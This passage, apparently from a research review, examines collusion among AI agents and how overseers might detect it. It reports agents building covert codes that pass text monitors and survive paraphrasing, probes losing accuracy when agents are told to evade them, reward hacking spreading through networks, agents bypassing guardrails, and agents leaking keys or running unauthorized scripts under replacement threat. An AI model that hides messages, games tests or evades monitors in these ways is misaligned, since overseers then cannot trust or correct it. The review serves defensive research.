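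The result translates into the bit counts that limit any covert channel. If the receiver's errors, at rate $e$, fall evenly on the three wrong answers, each message carries

$$I = \log_2 4 - H(e) - e\log_2 3$$

bits, where $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. At 98.8% accuracy this is about 1.9 bits out of a possible 2. A pair that could keep this up would need about 68 messages to pass a 128-bit key.

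Nobody asked for this channel, and the sender's instructions prohibited disclosure, but the scoring rewarded it. The team earned a point whenever the receiver blocked the right connection, and because the report was uninformative, the receiver could do that reliably only if the sender leaked the answer. The experiment therefore shows that capable agents may favor the score when a rule and a score conflict, and that they can work out a code while doing so, not that they leak secrets for no reason. Real jobs contain such conflicts, although few repeat the same four-way choice 60 times with immediate feedback.

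The monitor also judged each summary alone, while the receiver learned from the sequence and could reach 95.6% accuracy using only its latest eight rounds. A hub could avoid this disadvantage by logging the messages together with what the receiver does next. It would then have much of the same evidence as the receiver, and could look for wording that predicts the receiver's choices when the public content doesn't.

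A developer could also remove the feedback and memory that agents learn from. In a simpler version of the game, where the sender picked one of four ready-made sentences, Sol pairs reached 95% accuracy. In some of these games, feedback on the guesses stopped after round eight, and those pairs finished about 29 percentage points lower. Clearing the receiver's memory throughout the game brought accuracy close to chance. These results support Drexler's advice to make decisions one-off and avoid repeated dealings between the same systems. Following that advice would also stop the agents from learning to work together in legitimate ways.

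Even that doesn't remove everything, because for some families of sentences, fresh copies of Sol agreed on which sentence should stand for which value before any interaction.

### What paraphrasing removes

A hub that paraphrases every message can shrink a hidden channel that depends on wording, even without detecting it. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites tests by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing limited the codes they had built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte is somewhat under 200 English words. If free text could hide 0.1 bits per word without paraphrasing, a 200-word message would go from 20 hidden bits to about 4, and sending a 128-bit key would take more than 30 messages instead of 7.

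But agents can adapt to a paraphraser. Mathew and colleagues optimized one-bit signals against paraphrasers, and Denamganaï reports that recipients still read them correctly more than 90% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Dineen and colleagues first tested paraphrasing on agents that had learned a code without it. When a separate copy of Sol rewrote the final summaries in their games, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. By the formula above, that is a drop from 1.9 bits per message to about 0.14. They then started three new games in which the paraphraser rewrote every summary from the first round on, and all three pairs learned to communicate through it. Three games is a small sample, but the results show that paraphrasing can look stronger than it is when the agents have had no chance to adjust to it.

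A sender can hide a code in its choice of what to say, which even a perfect paraphraser preserves. For example, one accurate summary may start with the cause of a problem and another with its consequences, and a receiver can learn what the difference means.

The hub could go further and change the meaning of messages, for instance by dropping details or reordering the steps of a plan. Motwani and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Suppose an agent reports that it did task B before task A. The order may be a sensible response to something that happened, or it may be a signal. The hub can't distinguish these cases without access to what the agent observed. If it alters the report, the two agents will have different records of the same event, and later messages that refer to it may make no sense. Paraphrasing every message also adds delay.

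### What text monitors catch

A hub that only relays messages has to recognize hidden messages, and language models monitoring the traffic have done badly at this. Denamganaï ran 50 simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers. In 20 of them, two sellers were told to use a secret code. One monitor, which read only the messages of the seller who would have sent any coded messages, flagged none of the 50 markets. Another read every seller's messages and flagged 9 of the 10 markets in which nobody was colluding.

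Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, found that AI judges of a blackjack game also missed collusion or flagged honest play. One agent counted the cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to raise its bets, in a code the two had invented beforehand. A Claude Sonnet model shown examples of a different kind of collusion caught 11 of 20 colluding games. Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for suspicious behavior, flagged every game, honest or not, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* The judges could tell colluding games from honest ones only after seeing examples of the type of code in use, which an overseer will often not have.

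Denamganaï's alternative is to watch what the messages do. If a message contains a code, its intended partner should react to the exact wording, while an outsider in the same position should not. The test works on logged runs:

1. Take a prompt that the partner received, including the sender's message.
2. Run the partner's model on it several times and record how often it chooses each action.
3. Replace the message with a paraphrase and do the same again.
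4. Repeat both steps with a fresh copy of the model that has the partner's role and the public history, but not its private instructions or notes.

For each listener, the measure is the total variation distance between the two sets of actions,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|,$$

averaged over many messages, with a correction for random variation. The outsider's figure is then subtracted from the partner's. Suppose the partner holds its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% of the time after the paraphrase, and otherwise lowers it. Its distance is 0.6. If the outsider behaves the same way in both cases, its distance is zero and the gap is 0.6.

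The measured gaps were between 0.48 and 0.59 in the markets with a code and between −0.10 and −0.01 in the markets without one, including markets where two sellers shared a reward or announced their intentions openly. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* also compares recipients with and without the code, but it measures how much information they can extract. Denamganaï's measure shows whether the partner acts on that information, so it is evidence about the partner's conduct as well as the sender's.

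A hub that records everything the agents receive can easily run this test. But it has only been tried on one model, DeepSeek v4-flash, with agents who had been given a code and didn't know about the test. It also can't detect signals that survive paraphrasing. If the code lies in what a message means, the partner and the outsider will each react the same way to the paraphrase as to the original, and the gap will be zero.

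### Monitoring agents from several operators

An overseer who doesn't run all the agents can't replay their prompts. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, from August 2026, concerns this harder case. Its author, Ghanem, plans tests with 4, 8 or 16 agents that belong to different organizations and share a procurement market, a review process or a code repository. The detector sees messages, tool calls and their timing, and combines five kinds of evidence:

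- whether an agent's output predicts the outcome across repeated runs
- whether the outcome changes if the agents' identities are shuffled
- unusual word statistics
- the timing of messages and actions
- patterns in the use of tools

The detector's threshold, set on honest runs, limits the false alarm rate to 1% or 0.1%. The colluding agents then revise their code for up to eight rounds, trying to lower the detector's score without losing too much capacity. Planned baselines include a language model that reads transcripts, two earlier detectors that use only behavior, a search for unusual interaction patterns, paraphrasing, and a probe of the models' internals.

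The study supplies no evidence yet on how well any of this works. Ghanem labels every detection rate in it an illustrative placeholder that awaits measurement. It does contain a simpler, looser version of Cachin's limit. If the detector raises false alarms at rate $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ is the relative entropy between honest and colluding behavior (in natural-logarithm units), then the share of collusion it catches is at most

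$$\alpha + \sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

This version shows how much partial coverage limits detection. With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\epsilon$ at 0.5 for a whole record, no detector can catch more than 51%. If the detector sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to 26%. Full coverage is therefore a real advantage of a hub.

### Reading the agents' internal activations

A developer who runs the models can read their activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A simple classifier called a probe can learn to recognize patterns in these numbers. Rose and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, trained probes to tell colluding agents from honest ones, then combined the probe scores of all the agents in a group.

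The researchers trained the probes on examples from 50 committee scenarios, in which four agents discussed a choice and voted. In half the runs, two of the agents had secret instructions to push the worse option. The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining, on the blackjack game and on six other kinds of tasks, such as sabotaged code review and stock manipulation. They used four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect.

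Most results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On blackjack, the best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. With Llama 3.1 70B, one method caught every colluding game at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. But there were only 20 honest games, and having no false alarms in 20 games is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

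On the six other tasks, the best method caught 38% of collusion at the same nominal false-alarm rate. If 100 out of 100,000 runs involved collusion, a monitor this accurate would catch 38 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 27 would be real. The monitor might still be useful if a second, more expensive check followed each alarm, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to stop a team automatically.

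A more basic problem is that a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction to collude, since every colluding agent in the training data had received one and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents who received the same instruction, along with a note that they had decided to refuse. The published probe did no better than chance at separating refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text and recomputed the activations.

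Their comparison of monitors is also the most informative about false alarms, because it covers 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 honest or refusing groups. All the monitors below had a false-alarm rate of 1% and had to decide before the committee voted.

| Monitor | Collusion attempts caught |
| :- | :- |
| Classifier that knows every agent's public position in every round | 5% |
| Probe built by the published recipe | 6% |
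| Qwen3-14B reading the discussion | 10% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices to join or refuse | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |

The timing of detection matters because a vote for the wrong option reveals the collusion. A rule that flags such votes reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it, when an overseer could still intervene.

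The 86% in the last row mostly reflects the instruction. Detecting an instruction has some value, since an agent may pick up a bad one from a web page or file that the overseer never sees. Mohsin and Rahman gave all the agents the same prompt for the 45% probe and let them choose, so that probe had to learn something about the decision. More training examples didn't improve it. They also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, with no instruction in any prompt. The 86% probe still ranked those agents far above honest ones, with an AUROC of about 0.99. However, at its old threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups.

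The figures for text monitors are low because the public discussion often contained little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The colluders had planned in a private channel that the monitors couldn't read, and the blackjack players had also agreed on their code in one. A strict star has no private channels, so the planning messages would pass through the hub too. These experiments therefore understate what a text monitor at a hub could catch, at least until the agents find a code they don't need to discuss, as the Sol pairs did.

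Agents may also learn to evade probes. A version of the 86% probe caught 87% of attempts at baseline, 71% when Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, and 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Mohsin and Rahman did not train the agents to evade the probe, which would be a harder test.

Probes trained on instructed collusion have even more trouble detecting unprompted collusion. Rose and colleagues studied two agents that reviewed each other's work but, because of a software fault, couldn't see enough of it to judge. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The best of five probe methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were at chance. Only two of the 229 cases contained any stated reasoning about collusion, so some of the approvals may have been poor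 judgment. Mohsin and Rahman applied their own probe to other episodes from the same kind of setting and got 0.50. A simple word-based classifier got 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly in those episodes. It is therefore still worth monitoring agents' text as well as their activations.

Mixing models seems to make probing less reliable. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested a monitor that uses activations in simulated auctions. The monitor scored 0.993 when all the bidders ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. Drexler recommended using diverse systems because collusion should be harder among them, but a developer who follows that advice may lose some ability to detect collusion from activations. Developers who rent models from another company usually can't read activations in any case.

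### Odd wording in long-running simulations

Agents that work together for long enough may develop a jargon that can look like a code to anyone who joins late. Short experiments can't show this, but *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for simulations that capture behavior over weeks or months, including gradual drift. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a company that develops AI for businesses. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the company had run eight simulations with frontier models and that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. A company's findings on its own platform are a reason to run controlled tests, but they are weaker evidence than those tests would provide.

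Whether agents use strange vocabulary is weak evidence of whether they are hiding messages. Human teams often coin abbreviations to save effort, and agents under pressure to be brief have the same reason to, so a hub that searched for odd words would have flagged harmless shorthand. It would also have missed the code that Sol pairs developed, which used wording that the monitor passed as ordinary every time.

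Denamganaï's comparison is a better way to tell the two apart. The outsider in that test sees the whole public history, so it can learn any jargon the team developed in the open and should then react to it much as the partner does. A persistent difference between their reactions would suggest that the partner knows something that never appeared in the record.

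## Experiments that change which agents can talk to each other

A star topology is worth having only if the pattern of links between agents affects what a coalition can do. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 vary this pattern and measure how the agents behave and how well they do the task. Experiments on hidden messages can't show whether the pattern matters, because they keep it fixed and examine what agents write.

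None of these studies tests a monitored hub directly. A direct test would compare the harm the same coalition causes in a complete topology and in a star with a monitor at its hub. No such experiment is known. Researchers have tested stars with an ordinary agent at the center and, separately, a monitor that reads a private channel, so any conclusion about the two together is an inference.

### Jobs with a measurable best outcome

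The most detailed study is *Colosseum*, in which Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion partly by the drop in a team's score. They use three kinds of job. In the first, each agent represents a software engineer, and the team divides up tasks from a ticket system. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours but not the others', and finally claims one task or none. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tasks claimed, and falls with duplicate claims and the agents' costs. Those costs vary a lot. In one transcript, an agent put its cost at 1.12 for a review that suited its skills and at 24 to 60 for tasks in a field it didn't know.

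In the second job, hospital departments schedule patients over a week while another agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. In the third, agents agree on meeting times, and some have private appointments to work around.

The agents talk for several rounds and then commit to their choices. The scoring rule is explicit, so the researchers can work out what an agent would have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. An agent's regret is the difference between the best of those results and what it actually earned:

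$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's score, $x_i$ is its choice, and $x_{-i}$ is everyone else's choices. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. For example, if two coalition partners could have gained 1 and 3 points by switching tasks, and their four teammates outside the coalition could have gained 4, 4, 6 and 6, the average regrets are 2 and 5. The coalition advantage is then 5 − 2 = 3.

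A positive advantage means the partners came closer than their teammates to the best they could have done individually. Luck or good planning could also produce one, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear and central). They averaged its scores over three differently worded sets of instructions.

Three people rated 36 of the transcripts to check the judge's ratings. On whether collusion had occurred, the judge's ranking agreed fairly well with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order). On two narrower questions about manipulating other agents, the correlation was only 0.37 and 0.42. The human raters also agreed less with each other on those questions.

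### A private channel between two ordinary agents

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues compared a team that shared one public channel with the same team with an added private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The two agents kept their ordinary, benign instructions. The researchers presented the private channel exactly like the public one and didn't mention collusion. In another version, they told the pair to maximize their joint reward. The researchers tested 19 models and used the same ten random starting conditions for each version to compare matched runs.

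| Change after adding the private channel | Benign instructions | Told to favor the pair |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Models in which coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the judge's score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

In the benign version, 11 of the 19 models (57.89%) showed a rise, but this is weak evidence that most models collude unprompted, because any rise above zero counts, however small. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance. A fair coin tossed 19 times comes up heads at least 11 times in about a third of attempts.

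The averages over all 19 models are more informative. The judge's score rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with no gain or a loss. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion as mainly a matter of communication. The agents talk in ways that look collusive but do not reliably benefit from it.

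Even that description may be too strong for some of the conversations. In one published example, an agent with benign instructions privately claimed a task that suited it, suggested cheaper work for its partner, and proposed that they avoid duplicating each other's work, which an overseer might welcome. The judge scores mild coordination that could be normal cooperation as a 2, so the average could rise by half a point without any agents colluding.

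The researchers then increased the number of matched runs for GPT-4.1-mini from 10 to 50. With the private channel, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30) and the judge's score rose by 0.13 (interval −0.01 to 0.26). For this model, the channel seems to have affected the agents' actions more than their messages.

Nakamura and colleagues call this result exploratory because they picked the model after seeing its high advantage in the first round of tests. Among 19 noisy results, a high one is likely to be partly luck. The 50 runs also seem to include the original ten, so some of that luck would still affect the larger test. To save money, the researchers didn't repeat the larger test on other models. The result is a good reason to test them, but it is weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

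Across models, too, larger rises in the judge's score didn't come with larger gains in advantage. The correlation was −0.24, indistinguishable from zero. Writing style may explain part of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote at length and readily offered to coordinate, and its score rose more than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which mostly announced its choice in a sentence. A monitor that only reads messages could therefore mistake a talkative team for a collusive one.

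Agents that intended to collude weren't always good at it. Pairs running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, planned to favor themselves but gained little, even when they were allowed to choose first. They passed up better options. In a related test, agents told simply to maximize their coalition's reward gained a larger advantage than agents urged to deceive and manipulate.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the experiment, which is that the private channel gives two agents both secrecy and extra room to communicate. The extra room alone may help them coordinate, even if everyone can read their messages. To separate the two effects, a researcher could give the pair an equally large extra channel that the whole team can read. Until someone does, we can't tell from the results how much of any change would disappear if an overseer monitored the channel instead of removing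 it.

### Why fewer links are not always safer

Nakamura and colleagues repeated the private-channel test with different communication topologies. The complete topology, which has the most links, had lower regret and was the least susceptible to unprompted collusion over the added channel. The ranking is tentative because they give error bars for the comparison but no significance test, and most of their experiments used only five random starting conditions. Still, if removing links always made a team safer, we would expect the opposite result.

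One possible explanation is that a private channel is more useful when agents have few other channels. In a complete topology, the two partners can already message everyone directly, so the new channel gives them privacy but no shorter route. In a star, it also lets two outer agents bypass the center, which none of their teammates can do. If this is right, a coalition that finds a way around the hub of a star could gain a larger relative advantage than one in a team where everyone talks freely.

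The tests with false claims give another reason to keep some links. In the meeting task, Nakamura and colleagues had some agents falsely announce that a colleague would be away all week. When each lied about a different colleague, the other agents often rejected the claims in complete and star topologies. No two agents in those topologies are more than two steps apart, so an agent could check a claim against what others said. A chain has as many links as a star, so the distance between agents explains the star's result better than the number of links does.

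This protection was limited, as teams with more liars still generally scored lower, even where few agents believed the liars. When all the liars told the same story about the same colleague, belief in it rose roughly in line with the number of liars in most topologies. This case is more relevant to collusion because a coalition can agree on its story beforehand. Agents who check a claim by asking others may then hear it again from another member of the coalition.

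In a star, cross-checking also depends on what the center passes on. If a hub blocks messages between outer agents, or an orchestrator gives each agent only its own instructions, the agents have nothing to compare. A developer could then improve monitoring but make the team less able to catch lies itself.

*Corrupting Ties* found a similar pattern without a coalition. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with biased ones in tasks such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then counted how many later decisions changed. More later decisions changed in chains and closed loops than in fully connected and mesh networks. In a chain, the next agent sees only the bad answer, without the several others it would see in a dense network.

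### Where fewer links did help

Some evidence counts against dense networks. In *Topology Matters*, one agent held private personal data and another tried to extract it during ten rounds of teamwork. With six agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, 25% of the data leaked in the complete topology, 23% in the star and 13% in the chain. Other models leaked less, but the complete topology was usually among those that leaked the most.

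Leakage in the star topology averaged 23%, but it depended on where the attacker and the data holder sat. It was 31% when the center held the data, 26% when the center was the attacker, and 13% when both were outer agents. The published average weights these three cases equally, but 20 of the 30 possible placements involve two outer agents, so random placement would have given an average of about 18%. Between two outer agents, leakage was roughly half that in the complete topology, even though the star's center was an ordinary agent and not a monitor.

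However, the agent holding the data leaked it accidentally while trying to be helpful, and the information could be lost at each extra step. A colluding agent would pass the information on deliberately and could repeat it until it arrived. The experiment therefore supports sparse links as a protection against accidental leaks more than against collusion.

*Colosseum* also contains some evidence in the star's favor. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of agents in the ticket task to collude, gave them a private channel, and tested three ways for them to influence the rest of the team. The figures below are the coalition's average regret across three models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Kimi K2). Lower regret means the colluders did better for themselves.

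| Influence on teammates | Star | Complete | Random links |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Presenting poor choices as helpful | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Claiming authority | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Offering favors | 6.0 | 6.7 | 4.4 |

Without persuasion, the colluders did worst in the star with every model. But the star may have made it harder for everyone to find a suitable task, in which case the coalition lost nothing relative to its teammates. The star was also the only topology in which all three kinds of persuasion lowered the coalition's average regret. Outer agents there have only one neighbor to check information with, which may make them easier to mislead. Colluders who started with high regret may also have had more room to improve. Regret in individual runs ranged from 0 to 20, so none of these differences is reliable.

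A star network could also deter collusion by making agents unsure of one another. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a game in which each chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that chooses the hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, and one that chooses the stag gets nothing unless all the others do too. Before choosing, each agent sends a one-word message.

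When every agent could see every message, all four hunted the stag in 70% of rounds. This fell to zero when the researchers set up a star network and told the agents about it. But when they imposed the same network without telling the agents, all four hunted the stag in 80% of rounds, so the missing messages can't explain the drop. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know they can't see some messages start to worry about what the unseen players intend. The comparison isn't perfect, because when the researchers didn't tell the agents about the network, they also removed the number of players from the instructions.

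A pact against an overseer may have the same structure as the stag hunt, if it benefits the agents only when all of them join. Drexler recommended arranging tasks so that a single defector can make the scheme fail, and this game shows how limited visibility could make potential conspirators unwilling to risk joining. But the agents in the game were cooperating on something permitted. Limited visibility would presumably make honest teammates hesitate too, and it might not deter two colluders who trust each other because they run on the same model.

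### Agents with more control than the others

Who joins a coalition can matter as much as how its members communicate. In *Colosseum*'s hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues compared coalitions that included the provisioner, who controls shared supplies, with coalitions of only departments from one hospital. All agents could talk to one another, and the colluders usually also had a private channel.

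Coalitions that included the provisioner succeeded when they tried to benefit themselves. Their own regret was between 0.02 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team's overall regret was between 0.04 and 0.09, the same level as without collusion, so an overseer who watched only the team's total score would not have noticed the collusion. When the same coalitions tried to damage the team at their own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3. Departments without the provisioner had fewer useful actions available, and those that tried to benefit themselves covertly had a regret of 0.2 to 0.32.

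An orchestrator resembles the provisioner because it assigns work and decides what the other agents find out. Making one agent the center of a star creates the kind of role that Nakamura and colleagues recommend monitoring most closely. In *Corrupting Ties*, biased answers changed more decisions when planted at the center of a star than when planted at an outer agent.

El Mir and colleagues also tested a dishonest center by adding one agent that always promised to hunt the stag but always hunted the hare. The other agents chose the stag 50% of the time when everyone could see all messages, 28% in a star where the liar was an outer agent, and 13% in a star where the liar was the center. The drop from 50% to 28% is little evidence about the effect of lying, because agents in a star with no liar chose the stag only 24% of the time. But moving the liar to the center cut cooperation by about half.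 The test had only one adversary, so it shows how much a dishonest center can disrupt cooperation, not how well a coalition would do.

Agents can collude without a leader. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, simulated a social network and an online marketplace, typically with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. In some runs, a leader assigned tasks to the malicious agents. In others, they had no leader and took cues from what each other posted or promoted. The leaderless groups spread more misinformation and made more money from fraud. Ren and colleagues explain that agents under a leader behaved more alike and explored fewer approaches. The experiments used small models and didn't give the overseer a hub, but the results suggest that removing a ringleader wouldn't necessarily make a coalition less harmful.

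### A monitor on the private channel and a record of the facts

Nakamura and colleagues tested two countermeasures that left every link in place. The first test is the closest existing experiment to a monitored hub. Pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents in the ticket task had a private channel and instructions to favor themselves. A monitor running on the same model read everything they wrote there and posted any sign of a coalition on the public channel. Over 40 matched pairs of runs, average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 without the monitor to 0.42 with it. The reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 6.06, so the monitor very probably helped, but its effect could be anywhere from modest to complete.

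This suggests that an overseer may not need to cut a link if a monitor can read it. However, the monitor also told the whole team what it found, so the other agents could change their plans. A hub that records messages for later review without alerting the agents wouldn't have that effect. The colluders in the published examples also planned in plain English, whereas in the experiments by Dineen and colleagues, some pairs developed codes that got past a monitor reading every message.

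The monitor could also raise false alarms, because the researchers told it to flag any private agreement about who should take which task, whether or not it harmed anyone else. That rule fits an experiment in which the pair is known to be colluding. In an ordinary team, it would also flag two agents agreeing to avoid duplicate work, like the pair with benign instructions in the published example.

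To counter false claims, the researchers gave all the agents in the meeting task a record, which nobody could alter, of when the targeted colleague was free. Agents believed the lie in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none of 40 with it. The liars sent about as many messages as before, and about as many agents saw them, so the record must have worked by changing what the agents believed. No cases in 40 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The method also works only for facts an overseer can look up, such as a calendar entry or a test result, so it can't settle whether a proposed plan is good.

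### Cheating that spreads between neighbors

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other without any agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade working around the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that passed the faulty test.

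In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

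To study how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbors. In each network, one agent cheated in every round on Vaid's orders, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison can't prove that the neighbors were the cause, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its neighbors to cheat. The evidence for a causal effect comes from the team experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

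The networks also varied in how the links were arranged. In some, an agent's neighbors were mostly linked to each other, while in others Vaid shuffled the links so that they rarely were. About 26% of agents cheated in the clustered networks and 34% in the shuffled ones. Every agent had six neighbors in both, so the number of links again can't account for any difference. But the experiment had little statistical power to detect a difference of this size, so the result may not hold up. Cheating also didn't spread on every job, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second of two problems.

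The agents didn't coordinate toward a shared aim, so this isn't collusion in the usual sense. It still matters for the choice of topology, because the links that let agents check each other's claims also let them copy each other's cheats. In a star whose hub relays everything, a cheat by one outer agent could reach the whole team within two steps.

Vaid's results suggest that a monitor also has to hide bad work from other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents could still see the rejected code, and 59 of 172 cheated after seeing it. A hub that labels a cheat as rejected but passes it on could have the same problem. A blocking hub could withhold the code, but Vaid leaves testing this to future research.

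Blocking messages could also stop agents from warning each other. In networks where honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheating began, compared with 30% in networks where honest agents stayed silent. Warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it showed no verdict. A hub that holds messages for review should therefore let warnings through quickly.

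Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 agents working on math problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), some agents learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread. Other agents tried to counter it but had no tools to stop it. An overseer could, for example, let honest agents ask the hub to withdraw a teammate's work until someone has checked it.

Agents that can contact each other freely may also trade something they should protect for help with their jobs. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a study in which cheap coding models gave away secret keys when other agents offered to help them finish stalled tasks. Agents also ran untrusted scripts twice as often after hearing that they would be replaced if they failed. The doubling could still amount to a small number of cases, and stronger models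 might behave differently. A hub can stop keys from leaking if the agent doesn't disguise them, because a simple program can search every message for a key's exact text and block any message that contains it.

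## Experiments on coordination without any messages

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages if they can see the results of each other's actions, or if they already tend to make the same choices. A hub then has no message to block or rewrite. Most of the experiments are about prices, because a market gives agents a clear reason to coordinate and researchers a clear way to measure it.

### Why two sellers might keep prices high

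Suppose two sellers set their prices every week. Each earns 6 a week if both charge the competitive price and 10 if both charge a high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns 15 that week, but the rival then returns to the competitive price for good, so both earn 6 a week from then on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on patience. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the value a seller puts on a unit of profit next week compared with one this week. Cooperating forever is worth $10/(1-\delta)$, and undercutting is worth $15 + 6\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good when

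$$\delta \ge \frac{15-10}{15-6} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 0.56.$$

At $\delta = 0.5$, cooperating is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 21, so the seller undercuts. At $\delta = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 69, so the seller cooperates.

The threat works only if the rival notices the price cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the threshold for a rival who notices with probability $\rho$. If $D$ is the profit from undercutting, $C$ the profit from cooperating and $N$ the competitive profit, sellers can sustain the high price when

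$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho\,(C-N)}.$$

In the example, the threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.71 if the rival notices half the time, and to 0.93 if it notices one time in ten. A hub can therefore still have some influence by controlling what agents learn about each other's actions, but teammates usually need to see at least some of each other's work.

This calculation shows that sellers can sustain high prices, but not that they will reach them. Two sellers who always charge the competitive price also have no reason to change. Only experiments can show which outcome language models tend to reach.

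### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and didn't suggest cooperating or retaliating. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

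Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts. In one, the researchers told the agent not to undermine profitability, and in the other they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to what a single owner of both firms could earn.

The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose a price again. This raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much.

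The agents also punished each other, but much more mildly than the sellers in the example. Under the first prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent's own price was about 1 cent lower in the next period. The response was even weaker under the second prompt. Fear of retaliation is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Each firm's average profit was 27.19, a little under halfway from the competitive level of 22.29 to the monopoly level of 33.75. In follow-up work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

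The strength of the effect varies by model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second, but rarely reached the monopoly level.

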